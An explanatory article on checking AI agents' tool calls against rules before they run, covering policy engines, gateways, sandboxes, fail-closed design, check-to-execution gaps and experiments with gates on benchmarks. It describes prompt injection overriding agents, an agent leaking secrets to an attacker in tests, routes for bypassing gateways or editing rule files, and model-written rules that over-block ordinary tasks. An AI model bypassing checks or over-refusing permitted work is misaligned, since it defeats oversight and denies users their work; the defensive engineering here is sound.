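# Checking an AI agent's actions against rules before they run, and blocking when a rule cannot be evaluated

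## What it means to check an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes, such as paying a supplier, deleting a file or sending an email. A checker is a mechanism outside the model that holds each proposed action, tests it against rules, and lets it run only if the rules allow it. Usually each rule comes out true or false, and the checker allows or blocks the action accordingly. Sometimes a rule cannot be evaluated because a fact is missing, the rule is broken or the checker is down. Someone must decide in advance whether the action then runs anyway (failing open) or stays blocked (failing closed).

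Checking actions before they run is urgent in 2026 because agents now work on live systems, where a wrong action takes effect before anyone reads the log. In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes one disclosed case in which a configuration error gave the Gemini agent internet access during a cybersecurity test. The agent entered three real systems before it detected the mistake and stopped.

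### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. What follows is a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for developers who build on the company's Claude models:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one operation and gives its arguments.
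3. The application reads the request, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model makes another tool call, or it writes a final answer and the loop ends.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a sample call to a tool named "shell", whose arguments are a command that displays a file and the folder in which to run it. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can lead to hundreds of these calls.

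An agent's call to delete a file is only a few lines of text, and the file stays where it is until another program acts on them. The check should run after the agent makes a request and before that program carries it out.

Some tool calls run before the application can check them. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call only once it has finished. The developer therefore has to set limits beforehand, for instance by leaving the tool switched off. In Codex, the sandbox that restricts what a command can touch covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, have to supply their own guardrails. MCP itself defines no component that decides whether a particular call may run, as Microsoft points out in presenting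 its Agent Governance Toolkit.

### How a check differs from training, prompts and logs

Developers have other ways to keep an agent within bounds. Training changes which actions the model tends to propose. Operators can try to do the same for a single deployment through the prompt, for example by opening every conversation with an order never to refund more than $500. Both methods work only as far as the model complies. Developers can also review logs after the agent has acted. This can reveal that an agent emailed a customer's records to a stranger, and it may help prevent a repeat, but it can't stop an email that has already been sent.

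AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for a separate check largely because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in text that the model will read. A model receives both commands and data as tokens and does not reliably tell them apart, so planted text can override its instructions and get around its training. The text cannot change a rule that runs in another program. Developers could instead write the checks into each tool, which AWS concedes is more robust than a prompt, but rules spread across dozens of tools are hard to audit. AWS is arguing for its own product, and a separate check still leaves a gap because planted text can influence the arguments of a call that the rules allow, for example by sending a refund of a permitted amount to the wrong person.

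There is some measurement of the difference. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had agents work through a procurement project while a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each eligible step exactly once, unless the user ordered a redo, and to refuse blocked or cancelled steps. The researchers kept the task and the model fixed and varied only how the state of the project reached the agent. These are the shares of fully correct episodes for Qwen3-235B, running without reasoning before each turn:

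| What the agent had | Episodes fully correct |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.38 |
| An accurate checklist as well | 0.55 |
| A direct instruction each turn, such as "blocked" or "already done" | 0.84 |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused violating steps | 0.98 |

In one logged episode, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then booked that step again in the same reply.

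I would not read the 0.98 as a score for the agent, though.

The gate's design guarantees most of this result, since a dummy policy that booked every request it received scored 0.99 behind the same gate. When the model reasoned before each turn, the results with instructions and with the gate no longer differed significantly. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a gate built from the airline's policy raised the same model's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54, but it changed nothing for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise a cue in free text, the smaller model scored lower with enforcement than with the conversation alone because the gate misjudged the cues. This kind of check depends on the checker's answers being correct rather than on the model obeying the rules.

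### The parts of a checker

The enforcement point holds the action back while the policy engine evaluates the rules, then carries out the engine's decision. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets a standard for the messages between the two parts and calls the deciding side the "policy decision point". The enforcement point tells the engine who wants to act, what the action is, what it would act on and, optionally, the circumstances. The engine replies true or false, and the action must not go ahead if the reply is false. Because the engine does not handle the action itself, it depends on the enforcement point to describe the request correctly and carry out the reply.

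Some designs have more than two possible verdicts. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification uses allow, warn, deny and escalate, where escalate means passing the action to a person for a decision.

A rule can be a permission, which allows an action when its condition is true, or a prohibition, which forbids it. In Cedar, the rule language that AWS uses for agents, the keywords are "permit" and "forbid", and a forbid whose condition is true overrides any permit. One AWS example permits refunds below $500 and forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Research systems such as AgentSpec also check each action against developer-written rules.

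### The reference monitor

The design of checking each action before it runs is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that one of them would write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, following Graham and Denning. Each row stands for a user or program, each column stands for a thing it might reach, and each cell holds the allowed operations.

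Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always run, and if an operator suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because one that a user can alter guarantees nothing. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

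He then compared a commercial system of the day with them. The hardware of the HIS 635 confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of its operating system, GCOS III, ran with that check turned off, even while doing a user's work. Even if GCOS III itself was treated as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

The requirements apply to agents with little change. The checker must always run, which it doesn't if tools on a provider's servers bypass it. It must be tamper-proof, which it isn't if the agent's shell can edit the file that holds its rules. It must also be small enough to test completely, and a language model used as the policy engine is much too large for that.

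Anderson's scheme does not cover checks that return no answer. Looking up a cell in his table always gives a result, and he assumed hardware that either worked or tolerated faults. But a rule for an agent may depend on a fact stored in another service across a network, and that service may not reply.

### Default deny and failing closed

Default deny means that the checker blocks any action that no permission covers. In such a case, the engine has evaluated every rule without error and found no permission that applied. AWS's gateway works this way, blocking every tool call until a policy allows it. In older security writing, this principle is called fail-safe defaults.

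A rule is unevaluable when it applies to an action but the engine cannot determine whether the rule's condition is true or false. Failing closed on a rule's error means blocking the action in that case. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design record for an engine that tests agents' actions, requires this. The causes it lists include malformed input, a timeout in a backend service and a text pattern that fails to compile.

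When the whole checker is down, only the enforcement point can fail closed. Its request gets a server error or no response, and no engine is available to apply a policy about errors. Whether the enforcement point blocks the action depends on how a developer wrote it.

Gazitt and colleagues distinguish a denial from an error in the reply itself. A denial is a successful reply (HTTP status code 200) with the decision false. If the whole request fails, the reply is an error code such as 500 and contains no decision. If one evaluation in a batch hits an error, its decision defaults to false, and the engine can attach a note of the error. An enforcement point that reads only the decision will therefore treat such an error as an ordinary denial, and anyone who later reads its log may do the same.

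Denying by default and failing closed are independent settings, though people often treat them as one. A checker can deny by default and still allow an action when a prohibition can't be evaluated. AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026), from a small open-source project, classes an unrecognised tool, an expired approval and an unreachable gateway all as cases of failing closed, which does no harm if the operator wants to block all three.

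### A refund of $180

A shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes in, and the agent proposes a refund of $180. The shop has three rules:

| Rule | Kind | Fact it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refunds up to $500 | Permission | The amount | True, so R1 is satisfied |
| R2: refunds to accounts on fraud hold | Prohibition | The account's status, from the fraud service | No answer |
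| R3: refunds more than 90 days after the order | Prohibition | The date of the order | False, so R3 does not apply |

The fraud service has not replied, so the checker cannot determine whether the account is on hold. The checker itself is working, since the enforcement point has caught the call and the policy engine has evaluated R1 and R3. Default deny does not settle the case, because R1 covers the refund. If the account is on hold, letting the refund run sends $180 to a suspected fraudster. If the account is in good standing, stopping the refund denies an honest customer the money. That would be a false block, meaning that the checker has blocked an action that the rules, correctly evaluated, would have allowed. The checker has to decide whether to let the refund run before the fraud service replies.

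## How a proposed action is intercepted and described

A checker has to intercept the call for the $180 refund and turn it into a record that rules can test before it can decide whether to allow it. The model writes the call as text. The agent framework, the program that runs the loop, parses this text into a tool name and arguments and sends them to the shop's refund service, which moves the money. A developer can intercept the call in the framework, at a gateway on the way to the service, or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

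### A hook inside the agent framework

A hook is a function that the framework runs at a fixed point in the loop, here just before each tool call. It can read the tool's name, its arguments, and the conversation, and it covers tools that never use the network, such as one that edits a local file. Akto, a company that sells security software for agents, also suggests using hooks to inspect the agent's requests to its model, because those requests do not pass through the gateway.

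A hook cannot follow what happens inside a tool. If the agent asks to run a script, the hook receives the command but not the files the script opens or the addresses it contacts. A hook is also easy to remove. It runs alongside the agent's code, often with the same permissions, so the agent's developers can change it, and an agent with shell access may be able to edit the file that defines it.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

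A gateway is a separate server that the agent connects to instead of connecting to each tool. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes one example, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which gives an agent one address for all its tools and converts ordinary web services into MCP tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway submits every tool call to the engine before contacting the tool. In "enforce" mode, a denial stops the call. In "log only" mode, the engine only records its decision, so a team can test new rules but no call is blocked.

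The gateway receives the name and arguments of each call and a token that identifies the user. It does not receive the conversation, so its rules cannot depend on what the customer asked for unless a developer passes that along too. Planted text cannot change the gateway's rules, but anyone with administrator rights over the gateway can change them or switch the engine to "log only".

The main weakness of a gateway is that calls can bypass it. An agent that holds the refund service's password can call the service directly. Akto warns of a similar problem when a company puts a whole agent behind a gateway. Anyone else with permission to invoke the agent can bypass the gateway unless the operator makes the agent accept requests only from the gateway. For the same reason, the refund service should refuse every caller except the gateway.

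AgentCore also applies the rules before the agent has proposed anything. When the agent asks for its list of tools, the gateway evaluates the rules using the facts it already has, such as who the user is, and treats the arguments as unknown. AWS calls this partial evaluation. If the rules would deny every possible call to a tool, the gateway leaves that tool off the list. The refund tool would stay on the shop's list, because R1 permits some refunds.

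AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists, but planted text could supply the tool's name. The gateway would still check that call and block it. Filtering the tool list therefore mostly prevents calls that would be blocked anyway, and it adds another place where the checker can fail. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno (2025) describes attaching a policy engine to an existing gateway during the preview and getting the error "Policy evaluation failed for list tools". An agent that can't fetch its tool list may be unable to propose any action.

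According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can also screen the inputs of every call and the outputs of every authorised action for threats such as prompt injection. Screening an output can stop injected text from reaching the model, but it only happens after the action has run.

### The operating system or a sandbox

A sandbox confines a program no matter which tool call started it. The operating system handles every attempt to open a file, start another program or connect to an address, so a sandbox can stop steps inside a script that a hook cannot follow. However, it can't interpret the traffic, so it can't enforce a $500 refund limit. The $180 refund leaves the machine as encrypted data addressed to the refund service, and a refund of $1,800 would look the same. The sandbox can only block the connection altogether. Only the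 machine's administrator should be able to change the sandbox's settings. A mistake in those settings or a flaw in the sandbox can let the agent escape.

A sandbox and a gateway work well together. The sandbox can let the agent connect only to the gateway, which can then apply the limits on amounts. AWS has moved towards this combination with Greenlight, which it previewed in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a company can deploy the same rules to the gateway or to a sandbox called Strands Box. Greenlight blocks tools and network destinations by default.

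### Turning the call into a record

The gateway describes each call to the policy engine in a record with four parts: the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource (what it acts on) and the context (the circumstances). In AWS's worked example, a user's agent proposes a refund of $450:

| Part of the record | Value | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | user-123, with tags such as the username "refund-agent" | The user's token |
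| Action | RefundTool__process_refund | The tool name in the call |
| Resource | The refund gateway | The gateway's own identifier |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The arguments in the call |

The token is a JSON Web Token, a short text of claims about the user. The login service signs it, so any later change to the claims invalidates the signature. The example's rule permits a refund if the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500, so the engine allows this refund.

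The resource in this record is the gateway, not the order. The record doesn't include who placed order 12345, so the shop cannot yet enforce a rule that customers get refunds only on their own orders. The principal can also be too coarse. If several agents act under one user's token, the shop cannot write a rule that applies to only one of them. At its 2026 conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

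The engine also needs each fact in a form it can compare. AWS lists date comparisons as unsupported in its agent policies, although its blog post on Cedar includes a rule with a 90-day limit. Where the restriction holds, the shop would have to supply the order's age as a number of days before the engine could test R3.

### Facts from trusted sources and facts from the model

Some of these facts come from a source that the model cannot influence, and the model writes others. AWS illustrates the difference with a rule that permits bulk discounts for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier is a claim in the signed token, while the model supplies the quantity and product types as arguments in the tool call. The engine rejects arguments outside the permitted values, as AWS points out, but it accepts a false value within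 them.

Whether a wrong argument can mislead the engine depends on what the tool does with that argument. If the refund service pays whatever amount the call names, the amount in the record is accurate as long as the engine and the service receive the same call. Other arguments only describe the world, and the model can get them wrong without changing what the tool does. For example, AWS's 90-day rule reads the order date from the tool's input. If the model writes last week's date for an order from last year, the engine finds that the prohibition doesn't apply, and the refund goes ahead. The model might do this by mistake or because an attacker planted the date.

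The checker can fix this by looking up the date itself. In AgentCore, the lookup can go in the request interceptor, a small program that the operator supplies and the gateway runs before it consults the engine. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes an interceptor that replaces the token in the request with narrower credentials and adds context for the rules to use. The shop's interceptor could use the order number to fetch the date from the order database, then add the date to the request. Since the order number still comes from the model, the interceptor would also have to confirm that the order belongs to the customer.

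Trusted sources can be wrong too. A valid signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but the customer may have lost Platinum status since logging in. A database is a safe source only if the agent cannot write to it. If the support agent also has a tool that clears fraud holds, it could clear the hold on an account, which makes R2 false, and then issue the refund with the checker's approval.

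Each lookup also depends on another service that may not respond. In the shop's case, the checker cannot evaluate R2 because it needs a reply from the fraud service about the account. If the developers had let the model state whether the account was on hold, the checker could always have evaluated the rule, but the result would have been unreliable.

A badly written rule can produce a wrong decision even when the facts about the action are accurate. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so the engine would wrongly block a refund of exactly $500.

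### The gap between the check and the execution

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs. An employee might put the account on hold two seconds after the fraud service clears it, before the refund service has moved the money. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, works through the problem formally for agents. Write s for the state of the system and a for the action. A decision function D(s, a) returns allow, refuse or escalate, and a transition function T(s, a) gives the state after the action has run. In what Fernandez calls a split system, D and T run as separate steps, so this can happen:

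1. In state s the action is admissible, and D(s, a) returns allow.
2. An event outside the checker's control changes the state to s*, in which the action is no longer admissible.
3. The system acts on the decision it recorded and carries out T(s*, a).

An atomic system computes the decision and the new state in an indivisible step, so the second event cannot come between them. Fernandez's proof that split systems cannot give the same guarantee is short because it assumes that outside events can arrive at the worst possible moment.

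The result rules out several remedies. Better rules do not help, because the existing rules gave the right answer for the state they were given. Fresher data shortens the gap but does not close it. Checking again just before execution still leaves a gap between the second check and the execution. A database transaction does not help if the check happens before the transaction begins. Fernandez classes two widely used policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA), as split because both return a decision and leave another program to act on it. Fernandez classes only one system in the comparison as fully atomic, the Agent Control Protocol, which comes from the same series of papers.

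Fernandez accepts that the gap disappears where nothing else can change the state between the decision and the execution. The gap also matters much less for R1 and R3, which depend on the amount and the order date, because neither will change in the next two seconds. R2 depends on a status that an employee can change at any moment. Escalation makes the gap far longer, since a person may approve the refund hours after the engine passed it on. Fernandez shows that the system must also test an approved action against the current state, in the same step that carries it out.

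The gap can also open when the call changes after it has been checked. In the AgentCore design that HKU SPACE reposted, the interceptor alters the request first, Cedar evaluates the altered request, and the gateway sends that same request to the tool. By default, agentgateway instead runs authorization sixth in its sequence, external processing ninth and transformation tenth, so an operator who adds a transformation there may send the tool a request that no rule has tested. Akto runs its scan after any interceptor the customer already has, so that it checks the altered request.

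### Tying the decision to the action

One remedy is to make each decision valid for exactly one set of arguments. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools that blocks any side effect unless a decision record with the verdict "permit" already exists for that action. The layer first converts the action to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it, so that trivial differences in layout do not make one action look like two. The record also identifies the version of the rules that produced the verdict.

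Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, combine this binding with single-use permission and one-step execution. Their specification, EBL-Core, came out in September 2026 from a security company in Chengdu. In its worked example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice, and the agent proposes to send 7,500. The process then runs as follows:

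1. The checker puts the complete proposal into canonical form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. The agent may not leave a field open to fill in later.
2. The engine evaluates a root policy, which caps transfers at 10,000, and an operational policy, which caps them at 9,000. The operational policy can tighten the root policy but never loosen it.
3. The engine confirms that Alice is on the approved list, that the balance is sufficient and that enough people have approved. If any of this evidence is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory, the engine denies the transfer.
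4. If everything holds, the checker issues a grant for that one fingerprint.
5. When a program presents the grant, the checker confirms that the fingerprint, the policy versions and the facts still match. It marks the grant as used and makes the transfer, all in one step.

If someone changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the fingerprint no longer matches and the checker refuses the action. It also refuses if the approval has expired. If two programs present the same grant, only one can use it. This requires the programs to share one authoritative record of which grants are spent, because otherwise each could accept the same grant, even if it has a unique serial number.

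The prototype gave the expected result in all 34 tests of decisions and all 15 tests of altered, expired or reused grants. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests competed for a single grant and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 races between using a grant and revoking it all ended in a valid state. These results show that the design can run but are weak evidence about real payments. Wu and colleagues wrote both the specification and the tests, and the "transfer" took place in the memory of the program that held the lock. They also assumed, but did not test, that every route to the payment passes through the checker.

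The company's lock does not cover a real bank's ledger, so the bank would have to cooperate, for example by making the transfer only if the account is still in the state the engine checked. Where nobody can guarantee that the check and the action happen as a single step, EBL-Core requires a denial. Read literally, this rule would block every transfer through a payment service that offers no such condition.

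Another drawback of this strictness is that any change to the recorded context voids a grant. In the example, that context includes the account's balance and the ledger version. If a deposit arrives after the check, the transfer is safer than before, yet the checker refuses it until the engine evaluates it again. This could happen repeatedly on a busy account, and Wu and colleagues do not measure how often. It seems sensible to bind every decision to its exact arguments, which adds little overhead, and to reserve one-step execution for rules about balances, quotas and holds, which depend on facts that do change.

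### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The shop's $500 limit applies to each refund, so R1 would permit an agent to issue two refunds of $300 for a total of $600. Cedar cannot detect this because, as AWS explains, a policy's result depends only on the principal, action, resource, context and tags of the current request. To cap the total, the shop has to log every refund, add them up and put the sum into the record as another fact. A rule about sequences, such as one that forbids outside emails once the agent has read a customer's file, also needs a log of earlier calls.

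The checker should keep this history itself, because a model's report of its own past actions is untrusted. The history will contain only the calls that the checker intercepted, so a refund issued another way will be missing from the total. When several agents share a task, the history has to cover all of them. Wu and colleagues point to FORGE, a system that pairs its rules with a separate service for observing events, so that a rule can depend on what caused an action and apply across agents.

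Running totals bring back the gap between check and execution. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $1,000 a day, the total stands at $900, and two agents each propose an $80 refund at the same moment. Both checks read $900, calculate a new total of $980, and allow the refund, which brings the actual total to $1,060. To prevent this, the checker has to test the cap and add the amount to the total in a single step, before the money moves. If the refund then fails, the checker has to subtract the amount again, or the total stays too high and the checker can wrongly block a later refund. The store that holds the total must also be reachable for every refund. When it isn't, the checker can't evaluate the daily cap, even for a refund of $5.

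## Rules that ordinary code can decide

Checking a refund against the shop's $500 limit only requires comparing two numbers, which one line of ordinary code can do. The code gives the same result whenever it gets the same record, and anyone can read it to see why a refund failed. Ordinary code can also check many other rules for agents, such as a list of approved recipients or a ban on deleting files outside one folder. It can't check a rule against rude emails this way, because no simple test separates rude text from polite text.

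### Trigger, check and enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for rules that code can decide. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means a son called Bob, but the agent could pick a new employee with the same name. This rule makes the agent ask first unless the money is going to a family member:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
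trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer the agent has proposed. The check lists one or more conditions. Each condition is a Python function that reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far and returns true or false. An exclamation mark means "not". If every condition is true, AgentSpec carries out the response after "enforce", here asking the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it broke so that it can plan again.

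If the check is false, AgentSpec does nothing and the transfer runs. The transfer also runs if no rule has a matching trigger, so a developer who adds a second payment tool and forgets to write a rule for it leaves that tool unchecked. AgentSpec therefore allows actions by default, but it has a general trigger that covers every action, and one rule using it could stop any tool missing from an approved list.

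The conditions can only be true or false, even when a lookup fails. If the contacts database is down and the function returns false, "not a family member" becomes true in the transfer rule, and the user has to approve the transfer. But in a rule that stops payments to accounts on fraud hold, a false result from a failed lookup lets the payment run.

### How AgentSpec performed

Wang and colleagues first tried hand-written rules on a coding agent. They gave it 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 30 instructions in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91% of attempts in the other 23. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged 58 of them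 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the 91% applies to dangers that the rule writers already knew about.

Without rules, a household-robot agent carried out 79% of the instructions in the worst of ten hazard categories, which involved dropping or breaking things. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 of the 250 risky cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. This also protects objects that nobody thought to list. In the driving tests, the rules kept the vehicle within the law in every run of eight scenarios, such as a junction with a red light.

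Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average. The coding agent's runs averaged 25 seconds and the robot's about 10, so the delay is negligible unless a rule has to wait for a person or another model.

The rules did worse when a language model wrote them. OpenAI's o1 was given a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. For driving, it was given no examples, and its rules prevented five of the eight violations. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged cases that are risky) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of risky cases that are flagged) of 70.96%. But they also say the rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, which would make that figure the recall, so the two labels may be swapped. If so, the rules missed few risky cases, but almost three in ten of the actions they blocked were safe.

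Some of o1's rules were too broad. When asked to prevent damage from poured liquids, o1 banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. Other rules were too narrow, such as one for system files that covered only the files named in the examples.

In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran AgentSpec with model-written rules as a baseline for their own system. The agent's success rate on simulated household tasks was 34%, against 80% for a plain agent with no rules, and it completed none of 100 tasks on a simulated shopping site. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but results this low suggest that the rules were blocking much of the agent's ordinary work.

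### Rules about earlier actions

To enforce the rule "no external email after reading a confidential file", a checker needs only a state machine with two states, which record whether the agent has read such a file yet:

| Current state | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Read an ordinary file | Allow | Clear |
| Clear | Send an external email | Allow | Clear |
| Clear | Read a confidential file | Allow | Exposed |
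| Exposed | Read any file, or send an internal email | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Send an external email | Block | Exposed |

Suppose the agent reads a price list, emails a supplier, opens a salary file and then tries to email the supplier again. The checker allows the first three actions and blocks the last. It should switch its state to "Exposed" as soon as it allows the agent to open the salary file. If it waits for the file to arrive, the agent may have the contents before the state changes.

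Developers rarely write such tables by hand. *Sapien* (2026) uses regular expressions to describe allowed sequences of tool calls, and *Maris* (2025) uses a logic with timestamps to check the messages that agents send each other.

The drawback of this state machine is that it never returns to "Clear". An agent that opens one salary file in the morning can't email any supplier for the rest of the session. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handle this more finely. Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced which later actions. They write rules in Datalog, a language that came from database research. One rule reads:

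```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks action a if it sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Two more rules trace each dependency back through the graph, through any number of steps. In a system with several agents, an agent that never received anything derived from the salary file can still email suppliers.

The graph helps less with a single agent. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in its conversation, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. Once the salary file is in that conversation, every later email counts as containing a secret.

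Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on a GPT-4.1 mini agent that had to summarise a document containing a planted command. When the only safeguard was a warning in the prompt against leaks, the agent sent top-secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but the design should produce this result as long as the files are labelled correctly.

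### What a checker can enforce by blocking

Some rules are beyond any checker that only blocks, however good its code. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties, a result that *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) takes as its starting point. "Safety" has a technical meaning here. A property is a set of acceptable runs, where a run is the sequence of a program's actions. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the same definition to agents. For a policy P, it amounts to this:

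For every run x outside P, there is a number n such that x₁…xₙ followed by any continuation y is also outside P.

The email rule qualifies because no later action can undo a leak. Schneider's limit holds because a monitor must stop every unacceptable run without cutting off an acceptable one, and it can use only what has happened so far. To stop an unacceptable run, it must step in at some definite point. If an acceptable continuation still existed at that point, the monitor might be cutting off an acceptable run. So every unacceptable run must contain a point where no acceptable continuation remains, which is the definition of a safety property.

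Ray adds that the checker needs enough memory to recognise that point. One bit is enough for the email rule, but a daily limit on payments to each recipient requires a running total per recipient.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked what a monitor could do with more power. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) sets out the resulting types:

| Type of monitor | What it can do |
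|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program |
| Suppression automaton | Drop one action and let the program continue |
| Insertion automaton | Add actions of its own |
| Edit automaton | Drop actions and add them |

A checker that refuses a tool call and lets the agent continue is a suppression automaton. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't force the agent to do anything.

Ray shows the difference with the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". This is not a safety property, because a run with an unconfirmed payment can always still satisfy the rule if the confirmation comes next. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. If a checker must allow or block the payment at once, it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that would have been.

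Holding actions back is awkward with agents, though, because the model usually waits for the result of one tool call before it makes the next. An agent whose payment is on hold may never get as far as the confirmation. The theory also allows edit automata unlimited memory. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that with a fixed amount, they can enforce only some of the properties that a finite state machine can describe.

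Blocking actions can't enforce a duty such as "reply to the customer within 24 hours", because the agent breaks it by doing nothing. Without the deadline, "reply eventually" is not a safety property, because a reply could always come later. With the deadline, the duty is formally a safety property, because once 24 hours pass without a reply, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But the violation occurs through the passing of time, which a checker can observe but can't stop. A rule must therefore be a safety property to be enforceable by blocking, but not every safety property can be enforced this way.

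A developer can handle such duties in other ways. A timer could send a standard reply after 23 hours or alert an employee. AgentSpec can run a fixed action like this, but its general triggers are a change of state, a proposed action and the end of the task, so the developer would have to add a clock event. The checker could also block the agent from closing a ticket until someone has replied. This turns the duty into a rule that blocking can enforce, but the agent could still leave the ticket open forever.

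A program can also work out which actions a rule requires and tell the agent. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for a car's voice assistant, which must close every window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. With the four windows at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the program finds two required calls, one to close the driver's window and one to close the passenger's. It passes both to the model with the readings that justify them.

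### When a deterministic gate raises task success

Blocking some actions can help an agent complete its tasks, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' airline test. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this effect in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The booking tools in those tasks carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket, receive no error and report success. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool raising an error.

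Each of the four gates is a short function that reads the tool's name, its arguments and the database, then allows or rejects the call. A rejection includes a reason, so the agent can try something else. GPT-4o mini ran all 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. Success rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 to 21 points. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain in success, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

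The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of the tasks, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Because the gate checks the booking record, not the user's claims, agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 for agents without them.

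The gates were far from equally good. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. They also removed each gate in turn from a set of five, which included one that they left out of the main test:

| Gate | Calls rejected | Correct rejections | Change in success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
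| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Charge for baggage correctly | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Leave basic-economy bookings alone (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Keep the number of passengers fixed | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The baggage gate always gave the same answer to the same call, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. Even the passenger gate, which was never wrong, seemed to lower success, though this might be chance because the interval around the main result is wide. A correct rejection can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

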